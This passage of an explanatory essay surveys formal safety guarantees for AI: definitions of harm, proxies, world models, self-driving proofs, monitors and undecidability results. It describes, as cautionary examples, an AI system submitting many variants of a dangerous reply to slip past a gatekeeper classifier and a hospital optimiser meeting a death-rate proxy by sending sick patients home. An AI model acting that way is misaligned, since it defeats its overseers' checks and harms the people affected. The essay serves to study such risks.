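Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for drones, robots and medical devices. Higher-level specifications would provide more safety only if someone got them right. For example, a correct dose limit protects patients better than a flawed comprehensive definition of harm.

### Keeping a distance and giving advice

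Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least half a metre from every worker. With r(t) for the robot's position at time t and hᵢ(t) for the position of worker i:

∀t ∀i: ‖r(t) − hᵢ(t)‖ ≥ 0.5

The double bars stand for the distance between two points. Every term is something an engineer can measure. The formula is too strict, though, because a worker can walk up to a robot that is standing in a corner. A better version requires the robot's speed v(t) to be zero whenever someone is that close:

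∀t ∀i: ‖r(t) − hᵢ(t)‖ < 0.5 → v(t) = 0

The mistake was easy to find and correct because the formula has a clear meaning. Now take the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. For every reply y and person i:

∀y ∀i: Follows(i, y) → ¬Harms(y, i)

This is less exact, because Follows and Harms are only names without definitions. If the chatbot recommends two tablets and a day in bed, and the patient takes the tablets but goes to work, it's unclear whether the patient followed the advice. Harms is even harder to define. Chemotherapy can make patients ill for months and save their lives. When a patient gets worse, the cause may be the advice, the disease or the patient's own decision. A prover can't establish anything about an actual reply until somebody defines both terms.

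Dalrymple and colleagues use the chatbot as an example of a hard case. They consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult, and a model that wrongly classed a fatal dose as safe would still meet the requirement.

### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers have long disagreed about what harm is. Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead offer a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. It needs a causal model (equations for how events affect one another), a number u(o) for how good each outcome o is for the person, and a default d, which is roughly the level of well-being the person can expect. An action x with outcome o harms the person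 if:

1. u(o) < d, and
2. there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than if the diner had left one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default can reasonably include one, so a diner who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default doesn't include one, so the diner fails to benefit the waiter but does no harm.

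"Caused" also needs a definition. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. Without the heart attack he would still be dead, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow some facts to be held fixed while the event changes. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

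The same step gives an awkward answer in a case from *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson. A soldier is drowning while an officer watches from the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as would have happened either way. But the sniper waiting for a rescue attempt did not fire. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer had attempted the rescue, the soldier lives, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank.

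An AI system with a rule never to harm anyone would have to attempt this futile rescue. That error is at least cautious, but Richens and colleagues also describe one that permits harm. A hacker steals money from Bob, and a colleague takes pity on him and replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had before. If that is his default, the first condition fails and the theft counts as harmless. A gatekeeper using this definition could approve a theft whenever its world model predicted that somebody would replace the money.

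Richens and colleagues prefer to compare each action with a chosen default action. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern apply both approaches to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. A drastic treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Eighty percent of patients survive with either treatment.

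If the default action is to give no treatment, the mild treatment harms nobody. The drastic one harms 10 percent of patients, because half of the people it kills would have survived without it. Beckers and colleagues instead compare all the options and take a cure as the default. Under their definition, the drastic treatment harms all of the 20 percent it kills. The mild treatment harms 16 percent, because 20 percent die after receiving it and the drastic treatment would have saved four-fifths of them (assuming the treatments' effects are independent). A specification that allowed harm to at most 12 percent of patients would permit both treatments under the first definition and neither under the second.

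Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object to this kind of baseline because, under it, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A designer who uses this baseline needs a separate requirement that the system do some good.

The definition from Beckers and colleagues can also take a lot of computation to apply. In the worst case, deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as 3-SAT. They expect practical models to have few variables, but Richens and colleagues reply that even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, adopt the definition as a starting point and admit that using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

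### Measurable proxies

Designers who can't define harm can measure a proxy, something that usually accompanies it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, so a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

Suppose an AI system looks for the cheapest way to run a hospital, under a specification that at most 2 percent of patients die there. Of 1,000 people who need care, 900 are at low risk, and 9 of them die. The other 100 are seriously ill, and 30 of them die even with treatment. That makes 39 deaths, or 3.9 percent, so the system has to change how it runs the hospital to meet the specification.

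A system that can only rearrange staff may save some lives, which improves both the proxy and the outcome it stands for. One that can search every possible plan will find that it can send the 100 seriously ill patients home. Then 9 of the remaining 900 patients die in the hospital, a rate of 1 percent, and a verifier can prove that the plan meets the specification. But 60 of the 100 patients sent home also die, so total deaths rise from 39 to 69.

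Counting deaths at home would rule out this plan, but the system might then find one that leaves more patients alive but severely disabled. The designers chose a proxy to avoid writing a full definition of harm, and each correction brings the proxy closer to one.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This removes some of the optimization pressure, but it wouldn't have saved the hospital's patients. The system there already gained nothing by reducing deaths below 2 percent. It searched for the cheapest plan within that limit, and the plan it found happened to be terrible.

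### Learned concepts inside a formula

At level 4, a neural network supplies the meaning of a term that nobody can define. For example, a gatekeeper might enforce

∀y: Released(y) → D(y) < 0.01

where D(y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that reply y is dangerous. A short program can enforce this rule perfectly, but the guarantee is about the classifier's estimates, and those can be wrong. Suppose the classifier misses one dangerous reply in a thousand. If an AI system submits a thousand variants of a dangerous reply and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. An error rate that is tolerable with ordinary users may therefore be far too high for a system that searches for the errors.

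The training data can also leave a concept ambiguous. If every driver in a set of recordings stops at red lights, the drivers may care about obeying the lights or about avoiding collisions, and the difference matters when a light is broken. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources would not settle such questions. People usually can't inspect the trained network to see which concept it has learned.

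Designers can sometimes keep a learned concept out of the specification by describing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. For example, "the car never touches a pedestrian at speed" is mostly about positions and velocities, whereas nobody can state exactly what it means for a camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

### Narrow rules and missing science

A machine built for a narrow task may not need a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Each of these requirements covers only the danger it specifies, and a general-purpose assistant has too many possible uses for a short list of them to cover.

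Some proposals are much more ambitious. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking that DNA synthesisers prove their products safe for humans, and considers this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" away. Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is still unknown and that a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

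This is a strong objection to any specification that contains the phrase "safe for humans". It also applies to one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, a system that would verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. But it does not apply to a list of known pathogens. A synthesiser could refuse every order that contains, say, 50 consecutive letters from the genome of a listed virus such as smallpox. With L for the set of all such stretches:

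∀s: Made(s) → no 50-letter stretch of s is in L

Checking this only requires comparing letters. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible stretches of that length, so an unrelated sequence would almost never match by chance. A harmless relative of a listed virus might match, however. The rule would make some of the worst known pathogens harder to obtain, but it would not stop the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's example, because their virus is a new design.

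Dalrymple and colleagues call a specification conservative if its conditions are enough to ensure safety but stricter than necessary. For example, a synthesiser that made only sequences on an approved list would refuse a new virus even if nobody understood what the virus did. A laboratory that makes the same few diagnostic tests every day would lose little, but a research laboratory that needs new sequences would have to wait for somebody to approve each one.

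Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to work directly on threat modelling, which means setting out what could go wrong and why. Here, threat modelling complements formal specification, since it would produce the list of pathogens that the formula would enforce.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Somebody has to choose which pathogens go on the list, and whether the warehouse robot stops at half a metre or one metre. The longer distance prevents some injuries but slows the work. No proof can determine how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, so even a specification with exact terms is partly a political choice.

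In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car that drives at 80 percent of the speed limit halves the risk of a fatal crash, from one in a million trips to one in two million, but most people would prefer one that drives at the limit. Over a billion trips, the faster car would cause about 500 more deaths. A specification that minimises expected harm and places a high enough value on life requires the slower car, while one that treats tiny probabilities as zero, as people often do in daily life, permits the faster car. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to weigh how people actually treat such risks against how they should.

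A limit on total harm also ignores who suffers it. If a policy harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is the same whether they are spread randomly across the population or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the average harm to a group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. Someone has to decide in advance which groups count, how large a difference to allow and how heavy the penalty should be.

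Writing these choices down at least lets other people dispute them. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts a public specification with the hidden instructions that companies give their models.

ARIA is also paying for research on how to make the choices. Its call for proposals sought ways for diverse groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives the budget as £3.4 million. ARIA chose six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy. Ammann wants the resulting specifications to be close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. The methods of interest include bargaining solutions, which combine different people's preferences into one decision, even when some preferences are only partly known.

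John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. Suppose shopkeepers and residents must agree on a top speed for delivery robots on the pavement, or there will be no robots. The table shows how much each side would gain, on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Top speed | Shopkeepers | Residents | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 km/h | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 km/h | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

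Adding the gains favours 10 km/h. Nash's method multiplies them, which favours 6 km/h, because a product is small whenever one side gets almost nothing. Choosing between adding and multiplying is a political decision, and so is the rule about what happens without an agreement. For example, if the robots were already allowed to travel at 10 km/h, the shopkeepers could refuse to bargain.

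## Modelling the world the system acts in

Suppose the shopkeepers and residents agree on 6 km/h and add a rule that a moving robot must never touch a pedestrian. The robot's program only sends commands to the motors and brakes. Whether a command leads to a collision also depends on the pavement, the state of the brakes and what people do, so a proof about collisions needs a world model that connects commands to outcomes.

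Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if people managed to build it. The examples in the table are about the delivery robot.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | The robot learns from recordings of quiet streets |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network generates video of what would happen next |
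| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against known ones | An AI system proposes models of pedestrian traffic, and researchers check that it gives enough weight to published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers review every equation for braking and walking |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof derives the braking distance from the physics of rubber and stone |
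| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The program never commands a speed above 6 km/h |

Level 5 suits only specifications that hold whatever the world is like. No moving robot can satisfy the pedestrian rule at this level, because some possible worlds contain people who run at 100 km/h. Designers can use different levels within one system, such as a stricter model for the sensors than for social behaviour. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human users or the world economy will often need machine learning.

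### Covering people without predicting them

A world model can support a proof without being exact. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. With B for the set of possible behaviours:

B(world) ⊆ B(model)

The seL4 team proved the same relation between their code and its specification, and it is useful for the same reason. A safety property that holds for everything the model allows also holds for the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees. If the real temperature is 31, the model is accurate, though far from exact.

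To show that a model over-approximates a system, someone has to link each real state to a model state that represents it. Whenever the system can go from one state to another, the model must allow a step between the corresponding model states. Induction extends this from single steps to whole histories. A proof can cover every step of a piece of software, but the claim that a model allows every real step of a physical system ultimately comes from measurement.

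People are hard to predict, but a nondeterministic model only has to list what they may do, without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to establish the property for every possibility. Suppose the robot, travelling at 6 km/h (about 1.7 metres per second), can stop within one second, rolling 0.8 metres as it does so. If pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, a person can come 2 metres closer in that time. The gap shrinks by at most 2.8 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever it detects someone within 3 metres will be stationary before they touch. The proof covers even people who are drunk or trying to trip the robot up, as long as nobody moves faster than the model allows.

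That limit can severely restrict the robot's movement. To cover a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the robot would have to brake for anyone within 11 metres, and it would hardly move on a busy pavement. A probabilistic model could let it pass closer to people, perhaps by assuming that only one pedestrian in a thousand steps into its path. That assumption would become false if teenagers started stepping in front of robots for fun. A model can also combine the two methods by assigning probabilities to brake failures and treating people's behaviour as nondeterministic.

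### How small errors add up

Even a cautious model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

The model is right about the first step with probability at least 1 − e, and about all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, it takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

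| Chance of error per step | Guarantee after a million steps | Guarantee after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| One in a billion | 0.999 | 0.73 |

These are lower limits, and the robot may do much better, because many errors are harmless, such as when the model is wrong about someone on the far side of the street.

The bound assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most e, whatever happened in earlier steps. If e limits only each step's overall chance of error, averaged over what happened earlier, the guarantee falls to 1 − ne, which is 0 for a million steps when e is one in a million.

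Someone also has to estimate e. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion steps without an error, which is nine and a half years for one robot or three and a half days for a thousand. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it may no longer hold when, for example, a new kind of scooter comes on the market. An adversary is a worse problem, because someone who finds the one situation in a billion where the model fails can recreate it repeatedly.

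The system's own planning can have a similar effect. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Changing the software can also invalidate the estimate. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a simulator that predicts one car's accident rate almost perfectly. New driving software then does something odd once in a hundred million times, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator doesn't include this confusion because the old software never caused it.

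Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. This keeps n small in each proof, but risk still accumulates over successive periods. The main benefit is that before renewing approval, people can compare the model with what happened.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique is largely about world models. One objection is that biology and society have nothing like the complete rules a prover would need. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

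In comments on the critique, Steve Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of matter under everyday conditions. Even if they do, it doesn't help much, because nobody can use that theory to calculate what a virus will do in a lung. Ammann's suggestion to over-approximate is better. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This requires checking a long list of pairs instead of simulating a body. But it would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, while Dickson mentions other ways a DNA sequence could do harm. Ammann's larger plan, which adds a stock of antibodies against the dangerous proteins, is still beyond current capabilities.

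The objection mostly holds for society. Dickson asks whose mind a developer should model to predict whether a chatbot's reply will mislead someone, since the reader could repeat it in a speech or email it to anyone. Ammann excludes chatbots and also problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Interactions between programs can be just as hard to model. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, and a developer could rule this out only with a model that includes the database.

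Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies, correctly, that only exact predictions need complete data. The thermostat proof, for example, started from 18 degrees but works for any starting temperature up to 22, so a rough measurement is enough. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the stiffness of the spring. This limit can be calculated without simulating the motion.

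The reply fails when an unmeasured detail determines whether someone comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe. A model can allow for every kind of cell that might exist, but then nobody can use it to prove any drug safe.

A third objection is the lack of precedent. Dickson knows of no engineered system with a proof of safe behaviour in the physical world. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so verifying the software would leave most of the risk in place. Omohundro points to the world's five million bridges. Engineers build them from equations and tables of material properties, and a proof assistant could check that a new design follows the rules.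 But the proof would establish only that, and a malicious designer might find a bridge that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries.

Aviation is a better precedent. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions. The proof covers part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice. If Dickson means that proofs never cover physical behaviour, ACAS X is a counterexample, but Dickson is right that no precedent comes close to a proof about a general-purpose AI system.

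Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a machine matches the one in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann and Omohundro propose cryptographic authentication and hardware that erases its keys if someone tampers with it. This can work for the chatbot, because a zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that an answer came from the model the provider committed to, whatever machine it ran on. Such proofs still take far more computing than the answers. Authentication works less well for machines with moving parts. A signed certificate can identify a braking system when it leaves the factory, but it can't show how worn the brake pads are three years later. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need continual inspection, which seems right. People already accept this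 for aircraft and lifts, so the need for inspection is no reason to abandon the method.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to doubts about world models. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a system's model only has to be good enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

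### Proofs for self-driving cars

Driving is a fair test of these arguments because the physics is simple and companies have invested heavily in the technology. Testing alone would take too long to show that a car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They want cars to be a thousand times safer, and showing this would take some 30 billion miles of driving. Engineers would have to repeat those miles after any change to the planning software.

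No proof can show that a car will never be in an accident. A car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim to prove that the car never causes an accident, under a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the rule is to keep a distance d of at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

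Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it accelerates by at most a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and rates of a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels at most 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 29.4 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises these rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and proves that cars which follow them do not collide along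 the direction of the road. The proof covers every choice the rules allow, so it doesn't depend on how the driving software chooses.

The proof depends on the limits assumed for other drivers. If the front car hits a concrete block and stops instantly, it has exceeded the assumed braking rate, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 54 metres. With only 29.4 metres, it crashes at about 57 km/h. The designers could assume that any car may stop instantly, but then cars would have to leave such large gaps that roads would carry much less traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle the assumed limits with regulators.

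The proof also takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each misses an object in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both miss one in the same hour only once in 900 million hours. About 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to validate the sensors. But heavy snow can blind a camera and a laser scanner together, so the failures may well be related, and a second system that failed in the same hours as the first would add nothing.

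Another method is to measure perception errors and include them in the proof. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can supply a margin of error. Suppose engineers compare 999 of a camera's distance estimates with the true distances and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same kind of driving, its error will be no larger than the 990th with a probability of at least 99 percent. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe for every distance within that margin of the camera's estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises earlier work on camera-based systems for lacking a formal link between actual perception errors and safety, a link that such margins can provide.

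A 99 percent chance per image is weak for a car that processes many images a second. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that errors also depend on the situation. A camera may be accurate at 10 metres and poor at 80, so a single margin that covers both is wider than necessary at 10. Wide margins make the guarantee too cautious to be useful, and there can still be too many possible situations for the verifier to handle.

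None of this covers objects that nobody thought of. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. Over-approximation helps a little. A model can treat anything unfamiliar as an obstacle that may move in any direction at up to some speed, so the car doesn't have to recognise a kangaroo to avoid it. This works only if the sensors detect that something is there and the kangaroo moves no faster than the assumed limit.

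Self-driving cars now commonly use networks that learn to plan directly from sensor data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most published work on these systems offers better benchmark results but no formal guarantees. So the best proofs about driving concern rules a car could follow, while the evidence that the learned software drives safely is still mostly statistical.

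### Monitors and fallback controllers

The earlier gatekeeper design for a self-driving car relied on a monitor to check the world model's assumptions and on a simpler fallback controller that could brake for a parked lorry.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) shows by induction that a fallback can always be ready.

1. The car starts with a verified plan for reaching a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside.
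2. Before each move, the planner looks for one that will leave the car with another verified plan of this kind.
3. If the planner finds such a move, the car makes it and keeps the new plan. Otherwise the car carries out the old plan.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) checks these plans against the worst-case positions of other road users. As the check extends further ahead, those positions cover more of the road, and it becomes harder to find a move that passes.

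*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a language model in charge of ordinary driving decisions. The model ranks possible actions, such as slowing down in the same lane. A program translates each action into a formula, adds traffic rules, and calculates which positions the car could reach without hitting anything. If no action passes, or the language model fails to answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe path. Because the program over-approximates the reachable positions, an action is certainly impossible if it finds none, but finding some doesn't prove that a safe path exists. The guarantee therefore depends on the planner finding an actual path or the car having the fail-safe one to fall back on. Lin and colleagues also stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on accurate predictions of other traffic.

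A monitor can make up for a false assumption if the error shows in the data, there is still time to act, and the fallback doesn't rely on the same assumption. The thermostat whose sensor reads 3 degrees low doesn't meet the first condition, because every reading fits the model. A car that detects ice only when it brakes for a lorry doesn't meet the other two, because it has too little time left and its fallback, braking, also relies on the road having grip.

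Sometimes no safe fallback exists. A warehouse robot can stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over, so its fallback controller has to keep flying and find a runway, and the proof for that fallback needs its own world model. Other actions, such as releasing a virus, cannot be undone, and designers may learn from a monitor only afterwards that the guarantee did not apply. For these actions they have to rely entirely on the original world model, which is a good reason to demand a far smaller e or to leave the decision to people.

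### Learned models that a verifier can check

Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but a model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on how far the spring model differs from the real rubber, which hardly matters in table tennis but would in surgery.

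Learned models of more complicated surroundings usually have the same gap. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 163 works, conclude that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system safe. They describe a robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. If its model stops representing the obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path even though the model is right about nearly everything else. They also note that a physics simulator can come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on assumptions about its data. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that systems with learned world models still need structured knowledge of the physical and social environment.

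*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, together with an estimate of how far each model departs from reality. The agent would update this estimate as it collected data, and the verifier would withdraw its approval wherever the estimate became too large. A related method keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. This method is a learned version of nondeterminism, but it currently needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general settings.

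When the agent meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing it, and a standard verification tool would check that program against the specification. If a warehouse corridor were blocked, for example, the language model would revise the program and the verifier would check the new route. The verifier can find contradictions in the program and violations of the specification, but only further observation can show whether the program describes the real warehouse.

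Delgrange presents a research agenda and does not test the complete system. One example in the agenda shows a difficulty that better verifiers would not remove. A delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts that use the shortcut. A good verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, so the robot would avoid the forklifts but never collect the data needed to certify the shortcut. Somebody would have to study the traffic there by other means or let the robot try the shortcut without a guarantee.

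## Theorems on the limits of safety checking

The delivery robot's shortcut may be safe even if a verifier does not certify it, and better data about the forklifts would show whether it is. But better data cannot prevent every such failure. Even with a program's full code and surroundings that never change, no verifier can determine in every case whether the program is safe.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

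The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this correctly.

Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to find out whether p stops when given its own code. G loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own code, whatever D outputs about G is wrong, so D cannot exist.

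A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Let the forbidden action be opening a bank vault. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write this program:

Run M on w in a sealed simulation. If it stops, open the vault.

The new program opens the vault if and only if M stops on w. A checker that was right about every program would therefore decide whether M stops on w, for any M and w.

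Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof again relies on the halting problem. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property and a program q has it. Then the program "run M on w, and if it stops, behave like q" has the property exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide whether M stops. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

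A finite run can reveal that a program violates a prohibition, but watching a program that is still running cannot rule out a later violation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is true. A proof of the conjecture would let a checker accept this program, but there would still be other safe programs that the checker could not certify.

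### Checkers that refuse some safe programs

Both theorems concern a single checker for all programs. They still allow someone to prove a particular program safe, as people and AI agents have done for seL4 and xv6, and they allow a checker to reject any program whose safety it cannot decide.

Suppose a shop's agent writes scripts that pay refunds, and no script may pay more than $500. The scripts can contain yes-or-no conditions and payments of fixed amounts, but no loops. The checker adds up every amount in the script and accepts the script if the total is at most $500.

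| Script | Most it can pay | Checker's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $120 | $120 | $120 | Accept |
| Pay $300, then pay $300 again | $600 | $600 | Refuse |
| Pay $300 if the customer is new, and pay $300 if not | $300 | $600 | Refuse |

The checker never accepts an unsafe script. Without loops, each payment runs at most once, so a script cannot pay more than the total. But it rejects the third script, which is safe.

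A slower checker could try every combination of answers to a script's conditions and be right about every script in this language. Rice's theorem does not apply, because the language cannot express arbitrary programs. But a script with 40 conditions can have about a trillion combinations to check.

In a language that can express any program, every checker that never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program. It searches for evidence that would make the checker accept it, and opens the vault if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept this program, so the search never succeeds and the vault stays shut. Adding the program to a list of exceptions creates a new checker, and someone can construct another program of the same kind for that checker.

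Hardly anyone needs to run a program whose safety a checker can't determine. A checker only has to accept the programs people need and reject all unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that this is possible whenever some checkable list includes every needed program and no unsafe ones. Linux's built-in verifier for BPF programs works this way, rejecting any program it cannot show to be safe. Keel requires a proof with each program, so whoever wants the program accepted has to do the work of showing it is safe.

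The number of useful programs a checker refuses is a practical matter. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions in a simple language, and sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them as safe. Because these programs are tiny, the result is weak evidence about real software, where the refusal rate could be far higher.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker can settle any question about them, but not always quickly. If programs may run for at most T steps, a checker can run each one for T steps and see what it does. A checker that answers well before T steps must sometimes err or refuse to answer, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

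### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They give these words strict meanings:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
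- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a program R runs the AI system on R's own code to find out whether R always stops. If the system answers "always stops", R loops forever. Otherwise R stops. A safe system can't answer "always stops", because R would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So R stops, and a person who assumes that the system is safe can prove that R stops. The system can't solve a problem that the person has solved, so it is not an AGI.

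The result depends mainly on how AGI is defined. The person proves only that R stops if the system is safe. The system could print the same conditional statement without making a false claim, but only the plain answer "always stops" counts under the definition. The same construction applies to people. If R waits an hour for Alice's opinion instead of the system's, her colleagues can truthfully say that R always stops but Alice cannot, and nobody would conclude from this that she lacks general intelligence.

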